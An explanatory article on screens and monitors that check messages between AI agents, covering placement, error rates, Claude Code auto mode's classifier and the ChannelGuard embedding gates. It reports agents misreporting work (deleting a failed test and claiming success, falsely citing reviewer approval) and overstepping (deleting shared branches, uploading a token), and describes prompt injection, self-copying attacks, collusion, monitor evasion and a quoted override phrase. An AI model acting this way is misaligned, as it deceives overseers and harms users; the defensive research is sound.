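# AI systems that screen messages between other AI systems

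## What it means for one AI system to screen another's messages

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It reads its input, takes an action such as searching the web or changing a file, reads the result, and continues until the task is finished. Many AI applications now split a job among several agents, which send one another tasks, results and notes in ordinary text. Some developers put a screen between the agents. A screen is another model or program that reads their messages and can let them through, change them, flag them or block them. The closely related term "monitor" refers to a model that reads and scores what agents write or do, whether or not it can stop them.

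### One message through a pipeline

Suppose a small firm asks an AI application to find a good software library for reading invoices and add it to the firm's billing program. The request goes to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to two subagents, which report back to it. The research subagent can search the web, and the coding subagent can edit files and run commands.

The orchestrator asks the research subagent to compare libraries and recommend one. The subagent reads a dozen web pages and returns a four-sentence answer that includes a library's name and the command to install it. The orchestrator copies these into a new task for the coding subagent, which runs the command. A handoff is any point where a task, result or note passes from one agent to another, and this short job has several.

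By the end, a line of text from the open web has run as a command on the firm's computer, and nobody at the firm has read it. The coding subagent never saw the web pages, so it can't tell whether the command came from the library's own documentation or from a stranger's comment below it. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of safeguards from Oracle AI, traces the difficulty to the fact that messages between agents carry both data and instructions. A failure in one agent can therefore spread, through delegation, to tools that agent could not have used itself.

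### Where a screen can stand

A screen in front of the research subagent would read each web page before the subagent does. It would have the earliest chance to stop anything harmful, but it would also have to read a lot of harmless text. A screen on delegation would compare each new task with the firm's original request, and a task to install a library and also upload the customer list would stand out. A screen on results would read the subagent's result before the orchestrator builds on it. A monitor could instead read the whole conversation after the job ends, when it would have all the evidence but could not undo the command.

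Real products combine these positions. Anthropic puts a detector for planted instructions on the tool results that its coding agent, Claude Code, reads. It adds a check when an agent delegates a task, which can block the task, and another when the results come back, which can only warn. In the older version of the toolkit AG2 described on its *Safeguards* page, developers write a rule for each channel that names a sender, a receiver, a method of checking and a response. In the page's example, a hospital application with three agents, one rule hides patients' phone and social security numbers when the data analyst writes to the planner. The agent that texts patients still gets those details because it needs them.

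Checks can also cover fewer messages than a developer might assume. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. In the invoice example, they would screen only the firm's request and the final reply, not the messages in between. Developers can also attach checks to individual tools, but these run only on the tools they are attached to.

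*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025), a design proposal, compares ways of installing a screen. Placing a screen beside each agent is quick and specific, but requires more screens. A shared gateway for all traffic slows everything down and becomes a single point of failure. A listener that subscribes to all the traffic has the widest view of the three but cannot block a message.

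### What a screen reads, and what it can do

At minimum, a screen reads only the message, which is sometimes not enough to detect cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small test in which an agent must match orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score honestly, by matching more orders, or by removing unfinished orders from the list. In one scripted case, the agent matches three of six orders, removes the other three and gets a perfect score. Its final report is literally true, and only the record of its actions shows that it cheated.

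A screen may receive the agent's actions, earlier messages, or the reasoning the agent wrote before answering, along with the message itself. The guard in *MAS-Guard* receives the type, sender, receiver, content and context of each message or action, as well as everything that came before it. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes a monitor that judges each message by itself and a guardian that keeps a running history for every agent.

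Developers disagree about whether a monitor should read an agent's reasoning. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic deliberately strips out what the agent wrote about them. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads both tool use and reasoning after each session ends (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Reasoning can reveal an intention before any action does, but it can also look innocent even when the behavior is bad. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

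More evidence doesn't always help a monitor. Kezendirane gave a small one, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the full log of actions and then added a computed list of what each action had changed. With the list, the monitor caught 13 of 14 attempts to game the score under one of the prompts, up from 10, but it also wrongly flagged 20 of 35 honest failures, up from 10. Kezendirane also cites Martin and Roger (2026), who found that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity.

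A screen can pass a message, rewrite it, attach a warning, block it or bring in a person. AG2's rules can redact sensitive parts by matching a fixed text pattern or having a language model rewrite the passage. *MAS-Guard* can respond with reflection, which lets the event go ahead and sends the agent feedback so it can correct itself, or with confirmation, which holds the event until the user approves. When several of its checks disagree, it applies the strictest response. Unlike a block, a warning leaves the decision with the receiving agent, which may be the agent the message was written to mislead.

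### Four sources of a bad message

A bad recommendation from the research subagent may be an honest error. For example, the subagent may have misread a date and recommended a library that its maintainers abandoned years ago. A screen can find such an error only by checking the facts.

The same recommendation could result from prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. A web page might tell AI readers to install the library from a different address, and the subagent might pass that along without detecting the attack. The clue is an instruction that doesn't come from the user's request. If the screen is a language model, it is exposed to the same attack because it reads the same text. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on improving weak monitors, cites two studies of attacks on monitors.

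Or the sender may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its operator wants. Misalignment can be mundane. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and a team at the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, noted the removal in its reasoning, and told the user that it had converted the tests. Zhang counted severe overselling of this kind in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, so a bad message can also be about the screening itself.

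Error and misalignment are hard to tell apart in practice. Kezendirane's labels record what the agent did, and Kezendirane concedes that they cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. The distinction may hardly matter to an operator deciding whether to block one message, but it matters a good deal when deciding what to do next, because a confused agent needs better information, while a deceptive one should have less access.

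Coordination between agents is the hardest of the four to detect from a single handoff. The research subagent could recommend a library with a known weakness and the coding subagent could leave that weakness unfixed, with each step defensible by itself. Collusion is when two or more AI systems secretly work together against the operator's wishes. Gosmar and Dahl make it a main argument for a separate screening component, because collusion shows up across the system and an individual agent has only its local view. Agents might even hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and a screen could then read every word and miss the exchange.

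### Counting a screen's mistakes

A screen's false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks or flags. Each rate is calculated within its own group, and the two groups usually differ enormously in size.

Take 10,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful. A screen misses 20% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the rest.

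| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The screen catches 8 of the 10 harmful messages and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are right. This surprises people, because a screen that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones sounds accurate. Catching all ten harmful messages would raise the figure only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 44%. When harmful messages are rare, whether it is practical to take the alarms seriously depends on the false-positive rate.

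Screens that have been measured often perform worse than the one in the invented example. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models review agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating to raise a score) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). At the rates for sandbagging, a screen checking 10,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, would catch 8 and raise about 500 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't look feasible for catching nearly every case.

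Serious cases seem to be rare. Tarre writes that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no alerts at the top level. That is at most one moderate alert in 10,000 runs, far below a 1% false-positive rate. The alert count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

One way to handle false alarms is to have a second reader check the flagged messages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists layers that begin with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state rather than its words. The later layers are a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. In the worked example, a second reader that dismissed 95 of the 100 false alarms and kept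 all 8 catches would leave a person with 13 messages to check, but it would not catch the two harmful messages that had already passed the first screen.

Those misses are hard to count because somebody has to find them by other means. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and it counted the monitor's misses by running it on cases that staff had identified by hand. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still treats the monitor's totals as lower bounds.

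Both error rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold for an alarm. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the chance that a detector gives a random bad item a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise far too many false alarms at the threshold chosen for actual use.

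Attack success rate measures the whole application. It is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. An attack can fail because the screen stopped it or because the agent ignored it, so the figure means little without an unguarded run for comparison. Kachuee and colleagues report that *MAS-Guard* cut the overall attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3% compared with unguarded agents, depending on the model that ran the agents. They also required performance on harmless tasks to stay within the statistical margin of the unguarded system, a condition that prevents a screen from scoring perfectly by blocking everything.

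### Trusted and untrusted monitors

Operators also have to choose which model reads the messages. A trusted monitor is one that its operators think is too weak, or too well tested, to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. An untrusted monitor is as capable as the agent it watches and is often a copy of it. The field of AI control tries to get safe work out of models that may be working against their operators. Nearly all of its methods rely on a weaker, trusted monitor, according to *Back to Basics*. The monitor's suspicion score triggers an audit or a second attempt at the task, so the safety of the whole arrangement depends on how good the monitor is.

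A weak monitor may not understand what it reads. In Kezendirane's main comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUC of 0.64 at distinguishing attempts to game the score from honest failures that also left the score too high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.80 on the same inputs. Gemini could also do the task it was judging, succeeding in 9 of 10 clean runs, compared with the Llama model's 2. The data included only 14 gaming attempts, so Gemini's AUC is uncertain (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93), and the two models differ in ways other than ability.

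Gemini, the stronger monitor, also had a blind spot. Kezendirane scripted a trick that no prompt had mentioned, in which the agent pads its list with extra orders and completes those. Gemini usually described the padding correctly but did not flag it in any of the first 5 cases or the 25 that followed. The Llama model, given the full log, flagged all 25 of the later cases and none of 25 similar-looking honest cases, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. A simple program with two fixed rules beat both models on the tricks it was written for.

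A monitor as capable as the agent should follow the agent's work better, but it may share the agent's faults or aims if both come from the same model family. The evaluation group METR encountered a mild form of this problem when it used AI reviewers to read about 1,300 transcripts in its investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. One reviewer, OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading (METR, quoted by Hall and Thompson). METR added that its methods would not have been reliable if the reviewers had been deceptive.

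One apparent solution is to use a monitor from another developer, although models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Kachuee and colleagues used Gemma 4, a fairly small Google model with 26 billion parameters, to judge agents that ran on models from OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their threat model covers an adversary who manipulates inputs, messages or agents, but not a model with hidden aims of its own. Hall and Thompson ask whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company, but they have only begun to study this.

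## How Claude Code's auto mode checks work handed between agents

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users for permission to run commands or change files. People tire of these requests. Users approve 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and some developers turn on a setting that skips every check. In auto mode, a second Claude model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and became the default mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August.

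The classifier mostly judges actions, such as a command that deletes files. Anthropic also runs it when an agent delegates a task to a subagent and again when the subagent returns its results.

Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes examples of what the company wanted to stop. In one case, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. The company tuned the classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, and expects it to also stop some actions that come from prompt injection or a misaligned model. Anthropic's list of threats doesn't include collusion between agents.

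### From a tool result to an action

When Claude Code fetches a web page, the detector for planted instructions, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans the text before the agent reads it. The probe also scans file contents, command output and replies from outside tools. If something looks suspicious, the agent still receives the content, but the probe adds a warning to distrust it and go back to what the user asked for.

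The classifier checks actions when the agent attempts them, but many actions skip this check. Claude Code automatically allows file reads and searches. It also allows edits to files inside the project, since the developer can review those later with version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including running shell commands, making web requests, changing files outside the project and launching subagents. A user's own permission rules apply first, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones. It also suspends any rule that approves subagents in advance, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

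The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The slower second stage therefore delays only the small share of actions that the first stage flags.

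In both stages, the classifier checks actions against a list of things to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs or skipping a review. It must also decide whether the user authorized the specific action, because being related to the user's goal isn't enough. In Anthropic's example, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order to go ahead.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent is instructed to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In March, an unattended run that reached this limit ended. According to later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, which is a weaker safeguard against an agent that keeps trying blocked actions.

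### Delegation and return

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches. The orchestrator decides that this includes branches on the shared server and tells a subagent to delete nine of them by name. The subagent receives this instruction where a user's message would normally appear. A classifier that watched only the subagent would compare the deletions with the instruction and wrongly conclude that the user had asked for them, when the orchestrator had only guessed that the user wanted them.

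Anthropic therefore checks the task when an agent delegates it, while it is still recognizable as an agent's choice, and the check can stop the subagent from starting. In its March post, Anthropic describes this check as part of the system, but users seem to have received it only in June. In the release notes for v2.1.178, dated 15 June 2026, Anthropic lists the check as new and says it closes a gap in which "a subagent could request a blocked action without review". Earlier versions checked the subagent's actions and what it returned, but not the task description.

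While the subagent works, each of its actions is checked against the same rules as its parent's, and it can't choose a looser mode. When it finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. This second check exists because a subagent with a legitimate task can read a hostile web page partway through and start following an attacker's instructions.

If the classifier flags the subagent's history, Claude Code still returns the results to the orchestrator, with a security warning at the top. Anthropic doesn't fully explain this choice, but there are a few likely reasons. The subagent's actions have already run, so discarding its report would not undo them. Discarding it over a false alarm could also waste an hour of good work, whereas a false alarm at delegation only means rewriting the task. And the orchestrator's next actions still have to pass the classifier. If a separate safety check refuses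 to process the review, Claude Code marks the results as unreviewed and untrusted and returns them anyway.

The return check reviews actions. In the invoice example, if a stranger's comment misled the research subagent, its history would still be a dozen ordinary page requests, and the error would be in its four-sentence answer. The next chance to catch the error comes when the orchestrator passes the install command to the coding subagent, and the last when the coding subagent runs it. By default, auto mode allows packages that the project already declares, which would not cover this new one. But the user asked for a new library, so the classifier could reasonably treat that request as consent.

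Agents can also write to each other while they work. Separate Claude Code sessions became able to message each other in the first week of August, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). In the same period, Anthropic began sending such messages through the classifier before delivery. Classmethod welcomed this change in *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (2026). The default rules allow messages between agents in the same multi-agent session, so presumably the classifier blocks such a message only when the message breaks some other rule.

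Agents can also pass work through files, which get fewer checks. One agent can write a note into the project folder without the classifier checking it, and another can read it. The probe would scan the note for planted instructions, but nothing would compare it with the user's request until an agent acted on it.

Auto mode now covers more users than it did in August. According to the 2 December copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, and this is no longer limited to certain plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose baseline is 12 November, says that scripted runs and programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, still start in manual mode. Developers who use these to build their own chains of agents therefore have to switch auto mode on.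 Manual mode doesn't require approval to start a subagent, so it doesn't replace auto mode's check at delegation.

### What Anthropic hides from the classifier

Anthropic hides the agent's prose and tool results from the classifier, which receives only the user's messages, most of the tool calls and the project's standing instructions.

Auto mode removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent that is about to delete something can write, and believe, that the user implicitly approved it earlier or that the target is definitely its own. Auto mode also removes tool results because hostile text can enter through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, so the file can't mislead it. It still sees the command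 to send the passwords, which is harmful whatever prompted it.

Anthropic tried letting the classifier read both the agent's prose and the tool results, but it did worse on the test set of overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript included more of the agent's own framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic compromised by showing it user messages and tool calls. This approach complements OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning, since the actions of an agent that conceals its intentions can still trigger a rule.

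A drawback of auto mode is that its classifier often can't determine where the information in an agent's command came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the agent might have found that ID through a proper search of the cluster or made it up, and the classifier can't distinguish the two. Similarly, when a deletion command names its target only through a variable that an earlier command set, the classifier can't determine what the agent is about to delete. By default, it blocks the command until the user or the agent spells out the path.

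Anthropic has since restored some facts to the classifier's input, using a safer source. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. Because a program supplies this information, the agent cannot add its own interpretation.

The classifier can judge the contents of a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but it may see only the name of a script that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to clear out old build files and recompile a program. In one project it deletes only the build files, but in another, where someone has changed the build instructions, the same command deletes the source code and its history.

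An alternative called Caper runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then shows a separate model the results before making any changes permanent. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm under Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but with a GPT model as its classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so the result is stronger evidence against judging commands by their text than against Anthropic's own classifier. Caper has to cut off the network during the trial run because it can't undo anything sent outside.

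### The March 2026 results

Anthropic ran its own tests of the classifier on three sets of data. The first set was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False positives, ordinary calls (10,000) | Misses, overeager actions (52) | Misses, artificial leaks (1,000) |
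|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted this because few developers would keep using a tool that blocked as many harmless calls as the first stage does alone. If one tool call in a thousand is dangerous, then in 10,000 calls the first stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and block about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch about 8 and block about 40 harmless ones.

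At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 checked calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, assuming the calls are independent. This is why a block makes the agent look for another approach instead of ending the session.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only about 9 misses in 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 5.7% on artificial leaks is much more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but those cases were invented. The set of 52 is also biased, because it can't include dangerous actions that no one noticed at the time or afterwards.

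In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared history, but mistakenly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, the user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting anything, or might have approved something similar once before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

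Consent is much harder to judge when the request is vague. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which forbidden targets were close to permitted ones, such as someone else's job with nearly the same number. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because many were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. When an agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored items, it often edited the file that listed them instead. Even among the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

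Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases while Anthropic's came from ordinary work. The practical benefit in their test was small, with agents completing 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

### Human and automated approval

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for developers who already skip every check, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for those who read each request carefully. In August 2026, the company reported how many people read requests that carefully.

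The main evidence in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic paid through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

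Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Another 110 commands got past both. Having these testers review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse with time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance didn't decline in this way. However, the testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer about to change a live database might pay more attention. Real users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so people may be better at checking a plan than a long series of commands.

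Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

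In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than having people constantly approve actions. But he pointed out that the remaining 11% of dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about deliberate attacks.

### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic had two outside groups attack auto mode before it became the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again on those attacks and on others it had kept back. Over both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept back, the classifier now caught about half of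 those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. This suggests that the classifier improved generally, not just against the attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the work.

The other test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covered prompt injection. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

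That result is weak evidence that the screen works, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With no checks at all, the same models let through only 0.09% of attacks on average, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without checks and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs had also optimized its attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who studied the current system might do better.

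Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got an attack past auto mode. According to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and that real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

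### Claude on both sides

The agent and the classifier are both Claude models. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, unless the user has picked Sonnet 4.6 for the agent, in which case both run on Sonnet 4.6.

A model may be lenient toward its own work, and hiding the agent's prose from the classifier removes one way for that to happen. It doesn't help when an agent deletes too much because it misread "clean up", since the classifier may misread the request in the same way. Most of the March misses involved misread consent. Neither of Anthropic's two posts reports a test that gives the same actions to a classifier from another developer. Ji and colleagues' results can't settle the question either, because their agent was Sonnet 4.6 and the judge that scored the outcomes was also a Claude model, although a person who checked 50 of the judge's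 labels agreed with 44.

The two posts also give no separate figures for the handoff checks. Their numbers cover tool calls, dangerous commands and planted attacks. The miss rate for delegated tasks may be higher or lower than the classifier's 17% miss rate on actions, because a task may be a paragraph of plain English that leaves most of the actions open. For the check on returned work, a developer would need to know both the miss rate and how often the orchestrator changes what it does after receiving a warning.

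## ChannelGuard and fixed checks at every handoff

A planted instruction does more damage when it also tells the agent that reads it to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed this with instructions hidden in emails, PDFs and web pages. An agent that followed one would drop its own task, do something for the attacker and copy the instruction into its output for the next agent. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, attacks without the copying step rarely got past the second agent. In a simulated town where agents talked in random pairs, one infected agent led to the infection of all 10 residents in about 5 turns. In a town of 50, it took about 11.

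Lee and Tiwari also tested defenses. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted the attack to the symbol. Labelling each message with its sender's name cut attack success by only 5%. The two methods together stopped every attack in the test.

Those agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but newer models also pass harmful instructions along. An, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ACIArena*, a benchmark of attacks that start at one agent and spread to others. When Kachuee and colleagues ran 1,000 of its cases without a screen, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, 40% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and 58% for SpaceXAI's Grok-4.3. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker had found self-copying instructions that worked on its models in training. The company had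 seen no sign of such instructions in real incidents, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

### How ChannelGuard scores a message

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) designed *ChannelGuard* to check text at every handoff without using a language model to judge it. It uses a sentence encoder, a small program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. ChannelGuard compares every sentence in a message with 20 stored attack phrases, such as "Ignore all previous instructions and do the following instead."

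The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The highest similarity in the whole message is its risk score:

risk(*t*) = max cos(e(*s*), e(*b*)), over all sentences *s* in *t* and all phrases *b* in *B*

Here *t* is the message, *B* is the list of attack phrases and e gives a sentence's embedding. ChannelGuard blocks a message that scores 0.60 or more. If a message scores at least 0.42 but below 0.60, ChannelGuard keeps only its first two sentences. Messages that score lower pass unchanged.

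Suppose a tool returns three sentences whose closest matches score 0.12, 0.21 and 0.71. ChannelGuard takes the highest score, 0.71, as the risk score and blocks the message. The average, 0.35, would have passed, so using the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding one bad sentence in harmless text. If the attacker rewords the third sentence so that it scores 0.50, ChannelGuard keeps only the first two sentences, which happens to remove the attack. If it scores 0.40 instead, the whole message goes through.

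Shortening a message can fail to stop an attack that comes at the start. In the tests, planted instructions came at the end of tool results, and all attack runs with shortened tool results ended safely. Users' prompts often began with the attack, and only 41% to 77% of the attack runs with shortened prompts ended safely, depending on the model.

Hossain and colleagues tested ChannelGuard in an application where a planner divides a question among three workers and a final agent, the synthesizer, combines their answers. They put a check, which they call a gate, at six places:

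- between the user's request and the planner
- between the planner and each worker
- between a tool's result and the worker
- between shared memory and the worker
- between a worker's output and the memory or a safety verifier
- between the combined answers and the synthesizer

### What the gates stopped

The table gives attack success rates with and without ChannelGuard, each based on 30 runs. GPT-5 ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which applies its own safety filter. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are small open models that ran on a laptop with no such filter.

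| | GPT-5 | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection in the user's request | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| Reworded injection in the user's request | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |
| Injection in a tool's result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The improvements on direct injection for Qwen and Llama are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's drop from 10 successful attacks to 5 could be.

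The gate on tool results blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But only 2 of the 150 attacks had succeeded without ChannelGuard. The tool was also a mock-up that returned a clean fact followed by one of five attack sentences.

Rewording defeats the gates because a sentence can keep its meaning while its embedding moves away from all 20 phrases. Hossain and colleagues calculate roughly how far a blocked sentence's embedding would have to move to get past the gate, which is (*c* − 0.60)/√(1 − *c*²) for a sentence with similarity *c*. The distance was 1.15 for a blocked tool result with a similarity of 0.952, but only 0.16 for a blocked memory entry at 0.714. The median distance for blocked user requests was also small, at 0.14. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 let 30% of direct injections succeed on Qwen and 33% on Llama.

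The tests may also have favored the phrase list. An attack counted as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer, and three of the 20 phrases contain that marker. One of the three was the closest match in about half of all blocks on Qwen and Llama. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the marker with random text, the gates still blocked 178 of 180 tool and memory attacks on those models, so the marker wasn't essential there. They didn't repeat this check for direct injection.

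Hossain and colleagues removed the gates one at a time and repeated the direct injections. Without the gate on the user's request, attack success went back up to 73% on Qwen and 77% on Llama. Removing any other gate left both models' results unchanged. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from an ordinary input check, which a single-agent application could use just as well.

The gates between agents played little part in that experiment because the attack came in through the user's request. Even in the other tests, the gate between planner and workers seldom fired, and the gate before the synthesizer never did. The gate on workers' output fired more often when the attack altered the workers' tasks, blocking 79 of 120 such runs on Qwen and Llama. However, only 4 of the 120 attacks had succeeded without ChannelGuard, and 2 still succeeded with it.

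### Which layer stopped the attack

Hossain and colleagues wrote a program that checks the log of each run to see why attacks failed. If the marker is in the final answer, the program counts the attack as successful. Otherwise, it looks for a block by a ChannelGuard gate, then for a block by the cloud provider's filter, and credits the first one it finds. If it finds neither, it credits the model in the main results.

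The next table covers 90 tool and memory attacks on each model. The first three columns of figures show the results without ChannelGuard, and the last shows how many attacks its gates blocked.

| | Provider's filter | Model | Attack succeeded | Blocked by ChannelGuard when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Azure | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
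| Qwen | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Llama | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Four of the five models score perfectly without ChannelGuard, but most of GPT-5's score is due to Azure. Hossain and colleagues call protection from a model or provider "borrowed safety" because a developer who switches models or providers may lose it. ChannelGuard is part of the application and gives the same text the same score whichever model the agents use.

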